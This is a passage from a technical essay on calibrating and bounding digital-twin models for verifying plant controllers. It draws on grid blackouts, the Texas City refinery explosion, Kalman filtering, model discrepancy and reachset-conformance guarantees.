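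But matching one event doesn't show which model is right. Three engineers at Powertech Labs, a Canadian company, had also reproduced the growing swings, without any motors, mainly by changing how the loads responded to voltage. In a discussion printed with the paper, they argued that the direct-current line and the dams' automatic control had affected the swings but were not the fundamental cause. In their simulations, adjusting the stabilisers at three plants in Southern California was enough to prevent the collapse. Kosterev and colleagues replied that a program can produce growing swings in several ways, and that Powertech had chosen its loads without regard to what was connected that day. They agreed that the stabilisers needed attention, but their own simulations also pointed to additional capacitors as a remedy. Different models can agree with the same data, as Oreskes and colleagues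 described, and here they pointed to different repairs.

The reply is persuasive, since a model with realistic loads is more likely to work on another day. But loads remain the weak point. In slides for NASPI, a North American group that works on synchronised grid measurements, Kosterev (2013) says that engineers can tune a load model to reproduce past events accurately, but concedes that it predicts future responses "only in principle, and not in detail".

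In another comment on the paper, John Hauer of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory wrote that a regional working group had reported nearly all the modelling problems years earlier, with the arguable exception of the direct-current line. He linked the failure to act on them to the loss of engineering staff and shared knowledge as the industry restructured. After the blackout, according to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015), the region's coordinating council began to require performance tests of power plants, with updates every five years.

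### Settings that never reached the model

The western grid of 1996 ran mostly on large rotating generators. Solar farms, batteries and modern wind turbines connect through inverters, electronic converters whose response to a disturbance depends heavily on software. NERC (2025), which oversees grid reliability in North America, analysed ten large disturbances since 2016 in which inverter-connected plants unexpectedly cut their output, by nearly 15,000 megawatts in total. About two-thirds of that reduction occurred between 2020 and 2024. Planners had not predicted these events, and NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025), an alert to the industry, says its studies could not replicate the behaviour afterwards either.

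To find out why, NERC asked plant owners for their equipment settings and compared them with the settings in their models. The table gives some results from NERC's check of 150 plants. The grid-wide model is the one planners use for a whole interconnected region.

| Setting | Equipment agrees with the owner's model file | Equipment agrees with the grid-wide model |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the plant responds to changes in frequency | 87% | 87% |
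| How strongly it reduces output when frequency is high | 40% | 30% |
| Voltage at which its low-voltage mode starts | 38% | 27% |
| Voltage at which its high-voltage mode starts | 52% | 37% |

The model records matched one another much better than they matched the equipment. For the low-voltage setting, the model values that owners entered in NERC's form matched their model files in 93 per cent of cases, so anyone who compared only those records would have concluded that the data was in good order.

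The percentages don't show how large the mismatches were, and some may have been trivial. The equipment settings also came from the owners, several of whom relied entirely on manufacturers or consultants to fill in the form. NERC considered most of the data basic, but it had to extend its deadline because so few owners had the data readily available.

A wrong trip setting can cause a larger forecast error than a wrong coefficient. Suppose a 300-megawatt solar farm disconnects when the voltage exceeds 110 per cent of normal, but its model uses a threshold of 115 per cent. If a disturbance raises the voltage to 112 per cent, the model predicts no loss, but the grid loses all 300 megawatts. That loss may raise the voltage further and disconnect another plant.

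Here the errors came mainly from the models' parameters, which were wrong because equipment data was missing, though the models' structure also contributed. NERC considers standard library models good enough for building grid-wide cases, but wants equipment-specific models for detailed reliability studies. In a May 2025 alert, it advised owners to obtain reports comparing models with measured equipment behaviour, to check that the plant they had built matched the one they had studied, and to track every firmware update, because an update can return control settings to the factory defaults. Owners had to report on their progress, but they face no penalties for ignoring the advice.

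Grid engineers use "verification" in another sense, which fits NERC's comparison. Texas RE (2025), the body that monitors grid reliability in Texas, defines model verification as checking a model's structure and parameters against the design and settings documents. Many of the inverter models had failed this check before anyone compared them with a disturbance.

On 28 April 2025 continental Spain and Portugal lost power in the most severe European blackout in over 20 years. The official inquiry found no single cause, according to the summary in the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators. As voltage rose in southern Spain, protection systems disconnected generators that had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power. Each disconnection raised the voltage further and triggered more disconnections. POWER's *Anatomy of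 a Blackout* (2026) puts the total loss at more than 2.5 gigawatts in about 78 seconds.

The physics of this cascade is well understood, but to simulate it in advance, a modeller would have needed to know how thousands of particular machines would behave. Many Spanish wind and solar plants kept reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage, so when they reduced output they also absorbed less reactive power. Some conventional plants did not meet the requirements for reactive power, and many protection settings differed from the rules or from what the grid needed. A model based on the rules would therefore have represented the grid as more stable than it was.

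The data on small generators was even poorer. POWER reports that 208 megawatts of distributed wind and solar power went offline for unknown reasons just before the main cascade. The ENTSO-E briefing cites reports from one inverter company on the tripping of units below one megawatt, such as household solar panels. The trade publication Digital Substation adds that there were too few synchronised sensors to reconstruct the earlier oscillations fully.

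There is still some dispute about what the conventional plants should have done. Red Eléctrica (2025), which operates the Spanish grid and so has an interest in the answer, said that certain generators did not provide the dynamic voltage control that regulations required. The inquiry agrees that voltage support was ineffective, but notes that these generators' reactive power requirements did not specify dynamic behaviour. A modeller therefore couldn't have predicted the plants' response from the rules, even if every plant had obeyed them.

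The inquiry investigated a grid, not a particular simulation, so it doesn't show which model would have failed or by how much. Missing equipment data looks like the largest weakness, followed by parameters that differed from the requirements. The recommendations are consistent with this. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) recommends better monitoring and closer data exchange, and T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports a call for improved grid modelling.

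In a closed facility, one company owns the equipment and its engineers can read out every setting in an afternoon, whereas grid planners have to ask hundreds of owners. But a firmware update can still reset a pump controller, and the manufacturer may not disclose how that controller works.

### How much detail a proof can use

All three grid cases probably call for more detailed models for forecasting, but every added part gives the verifier more possibilities to cover. A grid model with 20 solar farms that can each be connected or disconnected has 2²⁰ combinations, just over a million, before it includes the order and timing of the disconnections. A detailed twin can simulate any one of these combinations, perhaps very accurately, and still be useless for proving something about all of them.

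A cruder model can avoid the problem. If each farm produces at most 100 megawatts, engineers can assume that any amount from 0 to 2,000 megawatts may disappear at any moment. A proof under that assumption covers every combination of farms tripping and doesn't depend on any trip setting. But the assumption may be too pessimistic to prove the claim, because there may be no controller that can cope with a sudden loss of 2,000 megawatts. In that case the engineers have to find out which farms can trip together, and add only that information to the model.

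The same approach works for the cooled tank. A fluid simulation might divide the liquid into a million cells, each with its own temperature, which is too many for any verifier to handle directly. Suppose the simulation and a set of temporary thermometers support the claim that no part of the liquid is ever more than 0.5 °C warmer than the average. Engineers can then keep the single number x and lower its upper limit from 5 to 4.5. At x = 4.5 with the valve shut, the next value can reach 4.55, so the controller now has to open the valve slightly near the top of the band. This restricts the controller a little but avoids adding a million variables to the model.

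Some changes are too abrupt to fit into a margin like this. The direct-current line of 1996 changed its mode of operation, and a solar farm that trips goes from full output to nothing. Widening w to cover such jumps would often make the range too wide for the verifier to prove anything. A simplified model therefore has to include the switch itself and the setting at which it acts, and somebody has to read that setting from the installed equipment.

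## Calibrating the twin against sensor data

An engineer can read a pump's trip setting from its control unit, but nobody can read off how much heat a dirty coil still transfers. Numbers of that kind have to come from measurements. Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its outputs agree with those measurements. For the cooled tank, it means finding the coefficients a and b in

new x = ax − bu + w

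where a was 0.9 and b was 0.5 in most of the examples so far. Engineers clean the plant's records and line up their timestamps, reconcile the meters with the laws of conservation, estimate the quantities that no sensor measures, fit the parameters, and test the result on records they kept out of the fit. A mistake at any of these steps can end up in a or b, and the verifier will then use the wrong number.

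### Clocks and late messages

Raw plant records contain gaps, stuck readings, hours when a technician had disconnected a sensor, and values capped at the limit of an instrument's range. Cleaning these up is mostly routine. But removing odd readings merely because they don't fit the model is dangerous, since they may be the only evidence of how large w can get.

Timing errors are harder to spot. Suppose the tank is 4 °C above its set temperature, and an operator sends u = 4 for one minute and then shuts the valve. Without disturbances, the deviations at one-minute intervals are 4, 1.6 and 1.44 °C. If the clock on the valve log runs one minute fast, the open valve is matched with the step from 1.6 to 1.44. The tank cools by that amount with the valve shut, so with a held at 0.9, the fitted b is zero. If the network delivers the readings 4 and 1.6 in the wrong order, the tank appears to have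 warmed from 1.6 to 4 with the cooling on, and the fitted b is −0.64.

In *Formal Verification of Digital Twins with the Temporal Logic of Actions*, Huang, Topcu and colleagues treat the data link as part of the twin that needs its own proof. Their test case is a drone that sends sensor readings about its structural health over Bluetooth and receives manoeuvre commands in return. They model each channel as a queue. Each sent message joins the queue, but the receiver can take a message from any of several positions, so a message can arrive late or after a newer one. A model checker works through every order in which the drone, the twin and the channels can act, within set limits on the number of sensors, the noise and the delay. The baseline version, with two sensors, had about 12.6 million distinct states and took 15 hours to check.

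Two of their rules would help with the tank. The twin may update its estimate only from a reading and a command from the same short time window, and it must discard any reading whose timestamp is no newer than that of the last one it used. Engineers who fit parameters later can still sort the stored messages by timestamp and keep those that arrived late. The checker also found that the drone could carry out a command from the twin that was no newer than the one it had just executed, because the receiving step didn't compare timestamps. Huang and colleagues added the comparison and say the mistake had not been obvious during early development.

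Timestamps help only if the clocks are right. If a thermometer's clock jumps an hour ahead and somebody then corrects it, a twin that accepts only newer readings will ignore that thermometer for the next hour. Huang and colleagues also assume, without proving it, that the sensors work and that the twin's predictive model is correct, so a faulty thermometer would pass every check on the link.

### Meters that disagree

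Conservation laws can expose some faulty sensors. Suppose the level in the tank is steady, but the feed meter reads 102 litres a minute and the outlet meter 98. At least one of them is wrong, because a steady level means that as much liquid leaves as enters. Data reconciliation changes the readings by the smallest amounts that satisfy the balance, and gives more weight to the better instrument. If the feed meter has a typical error of 1 litre and the outlet meter 2, engineers look for the flow q that minimises

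(102 − q)²/1² + (98 − q)²/2²

which is 101.2 litres a minute. They have to check the size of the mismatch before they accept this figure. With these two meters, a typical mismatch is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2 litres, so a mismatch of 4 is unremarkable. A mismatch of 12 would point to a leak or a broken meter, and averaging it away would hide the problem. A leak of 4 litres a minute would go unnoticed in a single pair of readings, although it would show up over a few hours because the mismatch would always have the same sign.

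An energy balance can measure the valve's effect separately. If the tank holds a tonne of water and b is 0.5, the cooling water must carry away about 35 kilowatts more for each unit of command. A flow meter and two thermometers on the cooling pipe can confirm this without any reading from the tank.

### The level transmitter at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers restarting a 170-foot tower after maintenance had pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without letting any out, until it overflowed. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the liquid stood at 158 feet, but the control system showed operators a level of 7.9 feet, according to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007).

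The instrument behind that display was a displacer, a body that hangs in the liquid and loses apparent weight as the liquid rises around it. It measured only a 5-foot span near the bottom of the tower. Once liquid had fully covered the displacer, the reading should have stayed at 100 per cent. But buoyancy also depends on density. The transmitter was calibrated for a liquid 0.8 times as dense as water. The hot liquid in the tower was only about 0.55 times as dense as water, and at that density a fully covered displacer reads 78 per cent. As the liquid warmed and became less dense, the displayed level fell while the tower filled.

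The transmitter worked when the CSB tested it afterwards. Its data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower held a different liquid, and the technicians who calibrated the transmitter didn't normally receive the sheet. A separate high-level alarm never sounded, probably because worn parts inside it were binding. The sight glass that technicians needed to check the transmitter was too dirty to see through.

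Control engineers call a state observable if the available measurements are enough to work it out. A tower's level can be unobservable even with a level transmitter. Once liquid covers the displacer, 10 feet and 158 feet of the same liquid give the same reading, and no software can tell them apart from that reading alone. Software can use flow measurements instead, because liquid that went in and didn't come out must still be in the tower. The CSB used such a balance to work out that the night shift had already filled the tower to 13 feet. The operators' screen showed product leaving the unit but not the liquid entering it. The outflow reading also stayed at 4,300 barrels a day after an operator had shut the valve, when little or nothing was flowing.

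A twin with access to the feed meter would therefore have had two conflicting sources for the level, and its estimate would have depended on which one its designers had rated as more accurate. If they had preferred the transmitter, each new reading would have pulled the estimate back towards 7.9 feet. For a safety claim, it is worth checking that each variable in the specification can be determined from at least two measurements based on different physical principles, over the whole range it could reach in an accident, a check the Texas City tower would have failed.

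### Estimating what no sensor measures

The usual way to combine a model with imperfect sensor readings is a Kalman filter, which alternates between predicting with the model and correcting that prediction with a reading. It also tracks how uncertain its estimate is.

Suppose the twin's current estimate of x is 3 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, and the command is u = 2. The filter predicts that the next x will be 0.9 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 1.7 °C. The variance of this prediction is the old variance times 0.9², plus the variance of the disturbance w. If w has a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, that gives 0.81 × 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.0724.

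Now the thermometer reads 2.1. The residual, which is the measurement minus the prediction, is 0.4. How far the filter moves towards the reading depends on the gain:

gain = prediction variance / (prediction variance + thermometer variance)

For a thermometer with a standard deviation of 0.2, the gain is 0.0724/0.1124, or 0.64. The new estimate is 1.7 + 0.64 × 0.4, which is about 1.96, and its standard deviation falls to 0.16. A less precise thermometer would have a smaller gain.

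The same method can estimate b as the coil gets dirty. Engineers add b to the states and assume it changes by a small random amount each minute. When the valve is open, a positive residual raises the estimate of x and lowers the estimate of b, because less cooling than expected would explain the extra warmth. When the valve is shut, the residuals contain no new information about b, so its uncertainty grows until the valve reopens. Estimating a this way is harder because a multiplies x, which is also unknown, so engineers have to replace the standard filter with an approximate one.

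A Kalman filter's stated uncertainty is only as accurate as its assumptions, one of which is that the thermometer's errors average zero. If the thermometer always reads 1 °C too low, the filter's estimate in this example settles about 0.94 °C too low, while its stated standard deviation is still about 0.15 °C. More readings don't help, because every reading contains the same error.

### Fitting a model that is slightly wrong

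To fit a and b, engineers typically choose the values that make the sum of squared residuals as small as possible. This works well if the equation has the right form. If it doesn't, the fit changes the parameters to make up for what the equation leaves out. Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed in 2001 to give that remaining error a term of its own. With v for the operating conditions, such as the valve setting, the equation in O’Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, is

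z = η(v, θ) + δ(v) + ε

Here z is a measurement, η the model's output, θ its parameters, and ε the measurement error. The new term δ is the model discrepancy, the error that remains when θ has its true value. It depends on the conditions, so it doesn't average out over repeated measurements as ε does.

Brynjarsdottir and O’Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, showed what happens without δ. They invented a simple machine that turns effort into work. At very low effort it produces 0.65 units of work per unit of effort, but friction lowers this as the effort rises, so the work from effort e is really 0.65e/(1 + 0.05e). The model leaves out friction and says that work is βe. The true value of β is 0.65. O'Hagan's slides give the estimates that result from fitting this straight line to noisy measurements, with their standard deviations in brackets:

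| Measurements | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |

With 91 measurements over the lower range, the estimate is more than six standard deviations from the truth. More data makes this worse, because the estimate settles on the wrong value while its stated uncertainty shrinks. The curve is so slight that, as O'Hagan notes, detecting it takes a lot of data.

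O'Hagan's other example is closer to a safety claim. An object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools, and the model gets the shape of the cooling slightly wrong. When fitted to 91 measurements that include the peak, the model estimates a maximum temperature of 11.85 with a standard deviation of 0.08. The real maximum is 12.17. If the safety limit were 12, this model would support a confident but false claim that the object stays below it.

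*Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) reports the same pattern for a simplified model of pressure, fitted to data simulated from a fuller model. The more the two models differed, the more biased the estimated resistance became. The estimated measurement noise also grew, which could serve as a warning in a plant. If a thermometer's estimated noise is three times what it was on the test bench, the equation is probably wrong.

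Kennedy and O'Hagan described δ with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves in which nearby conditions tend to have similar errors. For the simple machine, adding δ makes predictions accurate within the range of the data, and more data improves them. But the estimate of β becomes much more uncertain and still misses the true value of 0.65. More data also doesn't improve predictions at an effort of 6 when the data stops at 4.

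For any value of the parameter β, some discrepancy δ makes the model match reality perfectly, so the data can't show how to divide the total between them. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, get round this by fixing the average discrepancy in advance. In one of their examples, a ball falls with air resistance and the model ignores the air. The true gravitational acceleration is 10, but the model fits best with 7.41, and assuming that the discrepancy averages zero gives 7.755. The method gives 10 if the user enters the correct average discrepancy of 0.374 metres, but knowing that figure requires already understanding air resistance quite well.

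Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan used vaguer knowledge to constrain the discrepancy in their statistical model. They required it to be zero and flat at zero effort, and to become more negative with increasing effort at two chosen points. With these constraints they recovered the true β. Plant engineers often know this kind of thing about their equipment, for example that a valve delivers less extra cooling with each further turn.

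The difference matters when a new controller uses the equipment in new ways. Suppose the tank's cooling tails off at larger valve openings, as the machine's work does, so that a command of u removes 0.5u/(1 + 0.05u) degrees in a minute. The twin's estimate of 0.5u is nearly right at small openings, but at u = 10 it predicts 5 °C of cooling and the tank gets only 3.3 °C. If the old controller never opened the valve past 2, its data would not show this gap, and people would discover it only in an emergency.

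### Two twins with the same records

Even if the equation has exactly the right form, the records may not contain enough information to determine its coefficients, as with the two models that agreed under the rule u = 0.2x. A controller can pass on one such model and fail on another. Suppose the tank's feed has always been slightly warm, so x has stayed above zero, and the old controller has always set u = 0.4x. The twins 0.9x − 0.5u and 0.8x − 0.25u both reduce to 0.7x, as does any twin ax − bu with a − 0.4b = 0.7.

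Now suppose that a new controller keeps the valve shut and that w can be anything between −0.6 and 0.6. If w stays at 0.6, the deviation climbs towards 0.6/(1 − a), which is 6 °C when a = 0.9 and 3 °C when a = 0.8. The limit is 5 °C, so a verifier would reject the controller on the first twin and approve it on the second.

This problem is common in plants because controllers make the valve follow the temperature. It is easy to miss because fitting software will usually return some pair of coefficients, perhaps with small residuals. Engineers can look for it by checking whether the recorded commands ever varied at the same temperature. Records from a few cold nights may already be enough to separate the two coefficients, because the valve is shut when the tank is below its set temperature, and the readings from those hours depend only on the coefficient a. The cooling-water balance would also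 separate them, because b = 0.5 means about 35 kilowatts per unit of command and b = 0.25 only about 17.

If neither is available, the verifier can treat both twins as possible and require a controller that is safe on each, though this restricts the controller more. Here it would rule out keeping the valve shut but would allow the old rule, u = 0.4x, under which the deviation never exceeds 0.6/0.3, or 2 °C, on either twin.

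### Test signals and what they cost

Engineers can also create the missing information by adding a test signal to the command. Each minute, they add either one unit or nothing to the old controller's command, chosen at random. Because the choice doesn't depend on the temperature, any consistent difference between minutes with and without the extra unit must come from the valve. The extra unit cools the tank by 0.5 °C in one twin and 0.25 °C in the other.

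If w has a standard deviation of 0.2 °C and the thermometer is accurate, the standard error of the estimated b after n minutes is about 0.4/√n. It is 0.05 after an hour, which is a fifth of the gap between the twins, and about 0.026 after four hours. Halving the signal quadruples the time required for the same precision.

During the test the tank runs about 0.8 °C colder on average if b is 0.5, and its temperature varies more from minute to minute. Operators can raise the set temperature to make up for the lower average but not for the variation, so some of the product may fall outside its specification. The valve makes about 30 extra movements an hour, which wears it. Managers may reasonably prefer to run such tests during start-up or just before planned maintenance, but a tank that is starting up may behave differently from one in normal production.

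The test also has to be safe before anyone knows which twin is right. The tank test should stop whenever the deviation falls below zero, because the old controller can shut the valve but cannot warm the liquid. Larger signals would show how the valve behaves near u = 10, where the discrepancy may be greatest, but they could also most easily overcool the tank. Even in a closed facility, production schedules and safety limits restrict which conditions engineers can try.

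### Passing a test on average

Engineers check a calibrated twin by comparing its predictions with records they didn't use for fitting. Which records they hold back matters more than how many. If they hold back random minutes, almost every one looks just like neighbouring minutes in the fitted data. Holding back a whole season, or a week with an unusual feedstock, is a harder test. Even this test can't distinguish between the two twins above if the old controller was running during the held-back period.

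The twin's error also depends on the length of the forecast. Suppose the true a is 0.9, the twin uses 0.8, the valve is shut and w is steady at 0.4. The tank settles at 4 °C above its set temperature. From there, the twin predicts 3.6 °C for the next minute, an error of 0.4 °C. If the twin runs for several hours without corrections, it settles at 2 °C, half the true value. A proof over 24 hours uses the model without corrections from sensors, so engineers should also test the model without them.

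Residuals can also show what kind of error remains. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term when the residuals have a bias that depends on the inputs, or when predictions get worse under control conditions that the data didn't include. For the tank, engineers would plot the residuals against u and look for a slope or a curve. Untried conditions remain a problem, and the National Academies committee lists validation and uncertainty quantification outside the range of the data among the areas that need more research.

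The twin then often passes or fails based on an average. A contract might require a root-mean-square error (the square root of the mean squared error) below 0.2 °C. If the twin is wrong by 0.05 °C for 1,430 minutes of a day and by 2 °C for the other ten, its root-mean-square error is 0.17 °C, so it passes. But a proof that assumed w stays between −0.5 and 0.5 would have relied on a false assumption for those ten minutes, when the error was four times the assumed limit. Those minutes would matter most for safety if an unusually warm delivery arrived during them.

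Other averages can make the same errors look smaller. In a mean error, +2 and −2 cancel. Some rules divide the error by the average measured value, so a constant error of 4 °C in a tank at 80 °C would become only 5 per cent.

These rules work well for tasks such as predicting next month's energy bill, where the total matters and ten bad minutes barely change it. But a root-mean-square error of r over n readings guarantees only that no single error exceeds r√n. If r is 0.2 °C and there is one reading a minute, that limit is 7.6 °C over a day and 145 °C over a year, so for the same r, a longer test gives a weaker limit on the worst error. The limit also covers only minutes already recorded, whereas the verifier needs a bound that holds for future minutes too.

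## Bounding the difference between twin and plant

One way to get a bound that also holds for future minutes is to add a range of errors to the fitted equation, so that the twin predicts a band of possible temperatures instead of a single line. If the real tank's temperature always stays inside the band, anything the verifier proves about the whole band is also true of the tank. The range has to cover the combined effect of the weather, the thermometer's noise and the model discrepancy, but there is no need to estimate each one separately.

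### Three ways to be inside the model

Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, work with three definitions of conformance, each stricter than the one before:

- Reachset conformance: at each time step, every output the plant can produce lies in the model's reachable set for that step.
- Trace conformance: every complete sequence of outputs the plant can produce is a sequence the model can produce.
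- Simulation conformance: every complete sequence of states and outputs, taken together, is one the model can produce.

Each must hold for every starting state and every sequence of commands with which the plant may run.

Suppose the feed in the tank's twin is too warm or too cool by a constant amount throughout each run, changing the tank's temperature by at most 0.5 °C a minute. If the tank starts at its set temperature with the valve shut, the twin's reachable set after 20 minutes runs from 4.4 °C below the set temperature to 4.4 °C above it. In any single run, however, the twin's temperature never changes by more than 0.5 °C in a minute. A real tank that jumped from 4 °C below to 4 °C above between two readings would be within the reachable set at both times, so the jump would be compatible with reachset conformance but not with trace conformance.

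For a given sequence of commands, reachset conformance is enough to carry over the claim that x stays between −5 and 5, because that claim concerns one reading at a time. It isn't enough for claims about how fast the temperature changes, which might matter if the tank has a glass lining that rapid changes could crack. Trace conformance carries over these claims and any others about the outputs that engineers can write in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "after every alarm, the valve opens".

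Simulation conformance also carries over claims about states that are not outputs, such as the temperature of the cooling coil. But establishing it requires measuring those states, which is often impossible in a plant. Lützow and colleagues note that the measurements are available when the system being modelled is itself a detailed simulation. Engineers could therefore check the one-line tank equation against a fluid simulation with a million cells, but this would show only that the equation contains the simulation.

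Under all three definitions, the guarantee applies to instrument readings, so a thermometer that always reads too low goes undetected, as it does in a Kalman filter.

### Finding the smallest sufficient range

Too wide a range for w makes a proof impossible, so Lützow and colleagues look for the smallest ranges that contain every recorded run. They keep the nominal model, which is the equation with its fitted coefficients, and choose where uncertainty may enter, such as the initial state, the commands or the sensor readings. An optimiser then adjusts the width of the uncertainty at each place to make the reachable sets as small as possible while still containing every recorded run. Apart from a correction for nonlinear models, the size of the sets and the conditions for containing the runs are linear in the widths, so the search is a linear program, which standard software solves reliably.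 Most of their examples took seconds on an ordinary computer.

For the tank with an accurate thermometer, the difference in each recorded minute is the new x minus (0.9x − 0.5u). If the largest difference in either direction is 0.6, the smallest sufficient range for w is −0.6 to 0.6.

Allowing for thermometer errors means choosing one width for those errors and another for disturbances, and the records may not determine how to divide the total between them. Suppose one reading is 0.3 °C above the prediction and the next agrees with it. The thermometer may have been wrong once, or some heat may have entered the tank and left again. Allowing another 0.1 °C of thermometer error widens the band by 0.1 °C at every minute. The effect of another 0.1 °C of disturbance accumulates, adding about four times as much to the band in total over ten minutes. Where the records leave a choice, the optimiser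 will therefore attribute the difference to thermometer error. If the heat was real, the resulting band may fit every ten-minute run in the records and still be too narrow for a 24-hour proof.

Nonlinear models, such as the tank with a heat-producing reaction, need an extra step because their reachable sets usually cannot be computed exactly. The method replaces the model with a linear approximation around the expected path and adds an allowance for the approximation error. In tests on a simulated drone, leaving out this allowance reduced coverage under simulation conformance to about 70 per cent when disturbances were largest. Including it made the sets 7 to 30 per cent larger.

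Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, add the condition that the verifier must compute reachable sets at least as conservatively as the software that fitted the widths. Otherwise, it could calculate a narrower band from the same widths, and some of the recorded runs might fall outside it. Their method can also fit the coefficients, or the whole equation, along with the widths, but no optimiser is guaranteed to find the best answer to that harder problem in finite time.

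### A pendulum and an industrial robot

Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff tested their method on a simulated pendulum that was 5 per cent longer than the one in the nominal model. The torque, motion and angle reading had small random errors, and each run lasted ten steps of 0.05 seconds. They fitted models to 200 runs, checked them on 100 new runs and repeated this 50 times. The table shows the average share of new runs that each model contained.

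| Definition used for fitting | Each reading within its reachable set | Whole sequence of readings reproduced | Whole sequence of states and readings reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachset | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Trace | 99% | 98% | 5% |
| Simulation | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The model fitted for reachset conformance almost always contained the individual readings but never reproduced a whole new run. The model fitted for trace conformance, a stricter definition, reproduced whole new runs 98 per cent of the time with sets of nearly the same size. Simulation conformance required larger sets, which for the drone were about 67 per cent larger in each output dimension.

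A cruder method, which puts a box around the prediction errors and rescales it on held-back runs, did worse on the drone. Its sets were 30 per cent larger than those fitted for reachset conformance, and they contained 91 per cent of new runs on average, compared with 97 per cent for the trace-conformant model.

The robot data came from a real six-joint KUKA arm. The researchers cut half-second windows at random points from 34 recorded trajectories and fitted models to 200 of these windows. The reachset-conformant model contained about 98 per cent of new windows, and the sets for trace conformance were again the same size. Friction in a joint changes abruptly when the joint is almost still, and with simulation conformance the allowance for approximation error grew out of control over several steps. The researchers could not report a set size for that model, and a verifier could not have used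 it to predict several steps ahead.

This is better evidence than the pendulum that the method works on machinery, but its scope is narrow. The new windows came from the same 34 trajectories as the old ones, so the 98 per cent may not apply to movements the arm had never made. The researchers also smoothed the signals before fitting, and the guarantee covers only the smoothed versions. It therefore excludes any brief jerk that the filter removes, which could still matter to a technician standing next to the arm.

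### How many runs a guarantee takes

Lützow and Althoff concede that a finite number of measurements can check conformance but can't prove it. The measurements can support a statement about coverage, which is the probability that a new run stays within what the model allows.

The tank, with w as the only source of error, is the simplest case. The fitted bound is the largest disturbance in n recorded runs, so a new run falls outside the model only if its own largest disturbance exceeds this bound. If the recorded runs and the new run are independent draws from one distribution, each of the n + 1 runs is equally likely to contain the largest disturbance, so the new run exceeds the bound with probability at most 1/(n + 1). With d fitted widths, at most d of the runs determine the widths, and the average coverage is at least 1 − d/(n + 1).

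That is an average over all the records the plant might have produced, and an operator may happen to have recorded an unusually quiet period. Lützow and colleagues also give a bound that takes this into account. For a single fitted width it is:

confidence = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

This is the confidence that at most a share ε of future runs will fall outside the model. A share ε of runs exceed a certain size of disturbance. The fitted bound can be smaller than that size only if all n recorded runs stayed below it, which has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ.

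The next table applies the formula to the tank, using the fitted bound |w| ≤ 0.6, one-hour runs and a required confidence of 99.9 per cent.

| Share of future runs allowed outside | Runs needed | Time needed on one tank |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 135 | 6 days |
| 1% | 688 | 29 days |
| 0.1% | 6,905 | 9½ months |
| 0.01% | 69,075 | 7.9 years |

Even the last row permits almost one hour a year outside the model. Fitting more widths also takes more data. With five widths, as in the pendulum model, the last row would require about 148,000 runs, or almost 17 years. Lützow and colleagues therefore reduced the number of widths for the robot from at least 24 to 7. With 200 runs, going from 24 widths to 7 raises the guaranteed average coverage from 88 to 97 per cent.

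They also tested the bound by fitting the pendulum model 2,400 times. True coverage fell below the guaranteed level in 5 cases, fewer than the 24 allowed at the chosen confidence of 99 per cent. The guarantee therefore seems to hold when the runs are independent draws from one distribution, as they were in the simulation.

Consecutive hours at a plant are not independent, because they share the same batch of feedstock, the same weather and nearly the same amount of scale on the coil. As a result, 69,075 consecutive hours contain less information than the formula assumes.

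A company with 100 identical tanks could collect the hours in a month, but the guarantee would apply to a tank picked at random from the fleet. If one tank left the model in 1 per cent of its hours and the other 99 never did, the fleet would still meet the 0.01 per cent limit, but the people working next to the bad tank would face a rate 100 times that limit.

### Data from the old controller

A new AI controller breaks the assumption of a single distribution more seriously, because it is meant to run the plant differently. For the tank whose cooling tails off at larger valve openings, the tail-off causes a twin error of at most 0.09 °C while the old controller keeps u at or below 2, well within the fitted range of −0.6 to 0.6 °C. If the AI controller sends u = 10, the error is 1.67 °C, nearly three times the fitted limit, even without unusual weather or feedstock.

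Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) provide some experimental evidence of this effect in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*. They used a car brake on a test bench, where a hydraulic unit builds up pressure and a caliper presses the pads against the disk. They fitted a model to six braking tests with different temperatures and surface conditions, and its reachable sets also contained two tests they had held back. Then they doubled one setting of the pressure controller, which made it react more strongly to errors. In the next test, the pressure rose faster and was outside the original model's reachable sets for part of the time between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds.

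That is only one run, and the old model's guarantee was already weak, since the formula for average coverage gives 1 − 6/7, or 14 per cent, with six fitted widths and six tests. But the pressure left the sets as one would expect with a more aggressive controller, and an AI controller may differ from its predecessor by much more than one doubled setting.

Random test commands are only a partial remedy. If engineers choose between two commands by coin toss every minute, there are 2⁶⁰ possible sequences in an hour, about a billion billion. A model that covers 99.99 per cent of these test runs could still fail on more than 100 trillion sequences, and the AI controller might use one of those every day. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff note more generally that if engineers design the test runs, the bound holds only for runs designed in the same way, not for normal operation.

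Engineers could instead record runs under the AI controller, with a person or a backup controller ready to take over. This gives the right distribution, except for interrupted runs, but it means operating the controller before anyone has proved it safe, and retraining the controller would change the distribution again. An easier option is to cap its commands at u = 2 until bench tests show how the valve behaves at larger openings. Those tests can measure how the valve responds to each command, regardless of which software sends it, so engineers can then correct the equation instead of widening w.

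### When a run leaves the model

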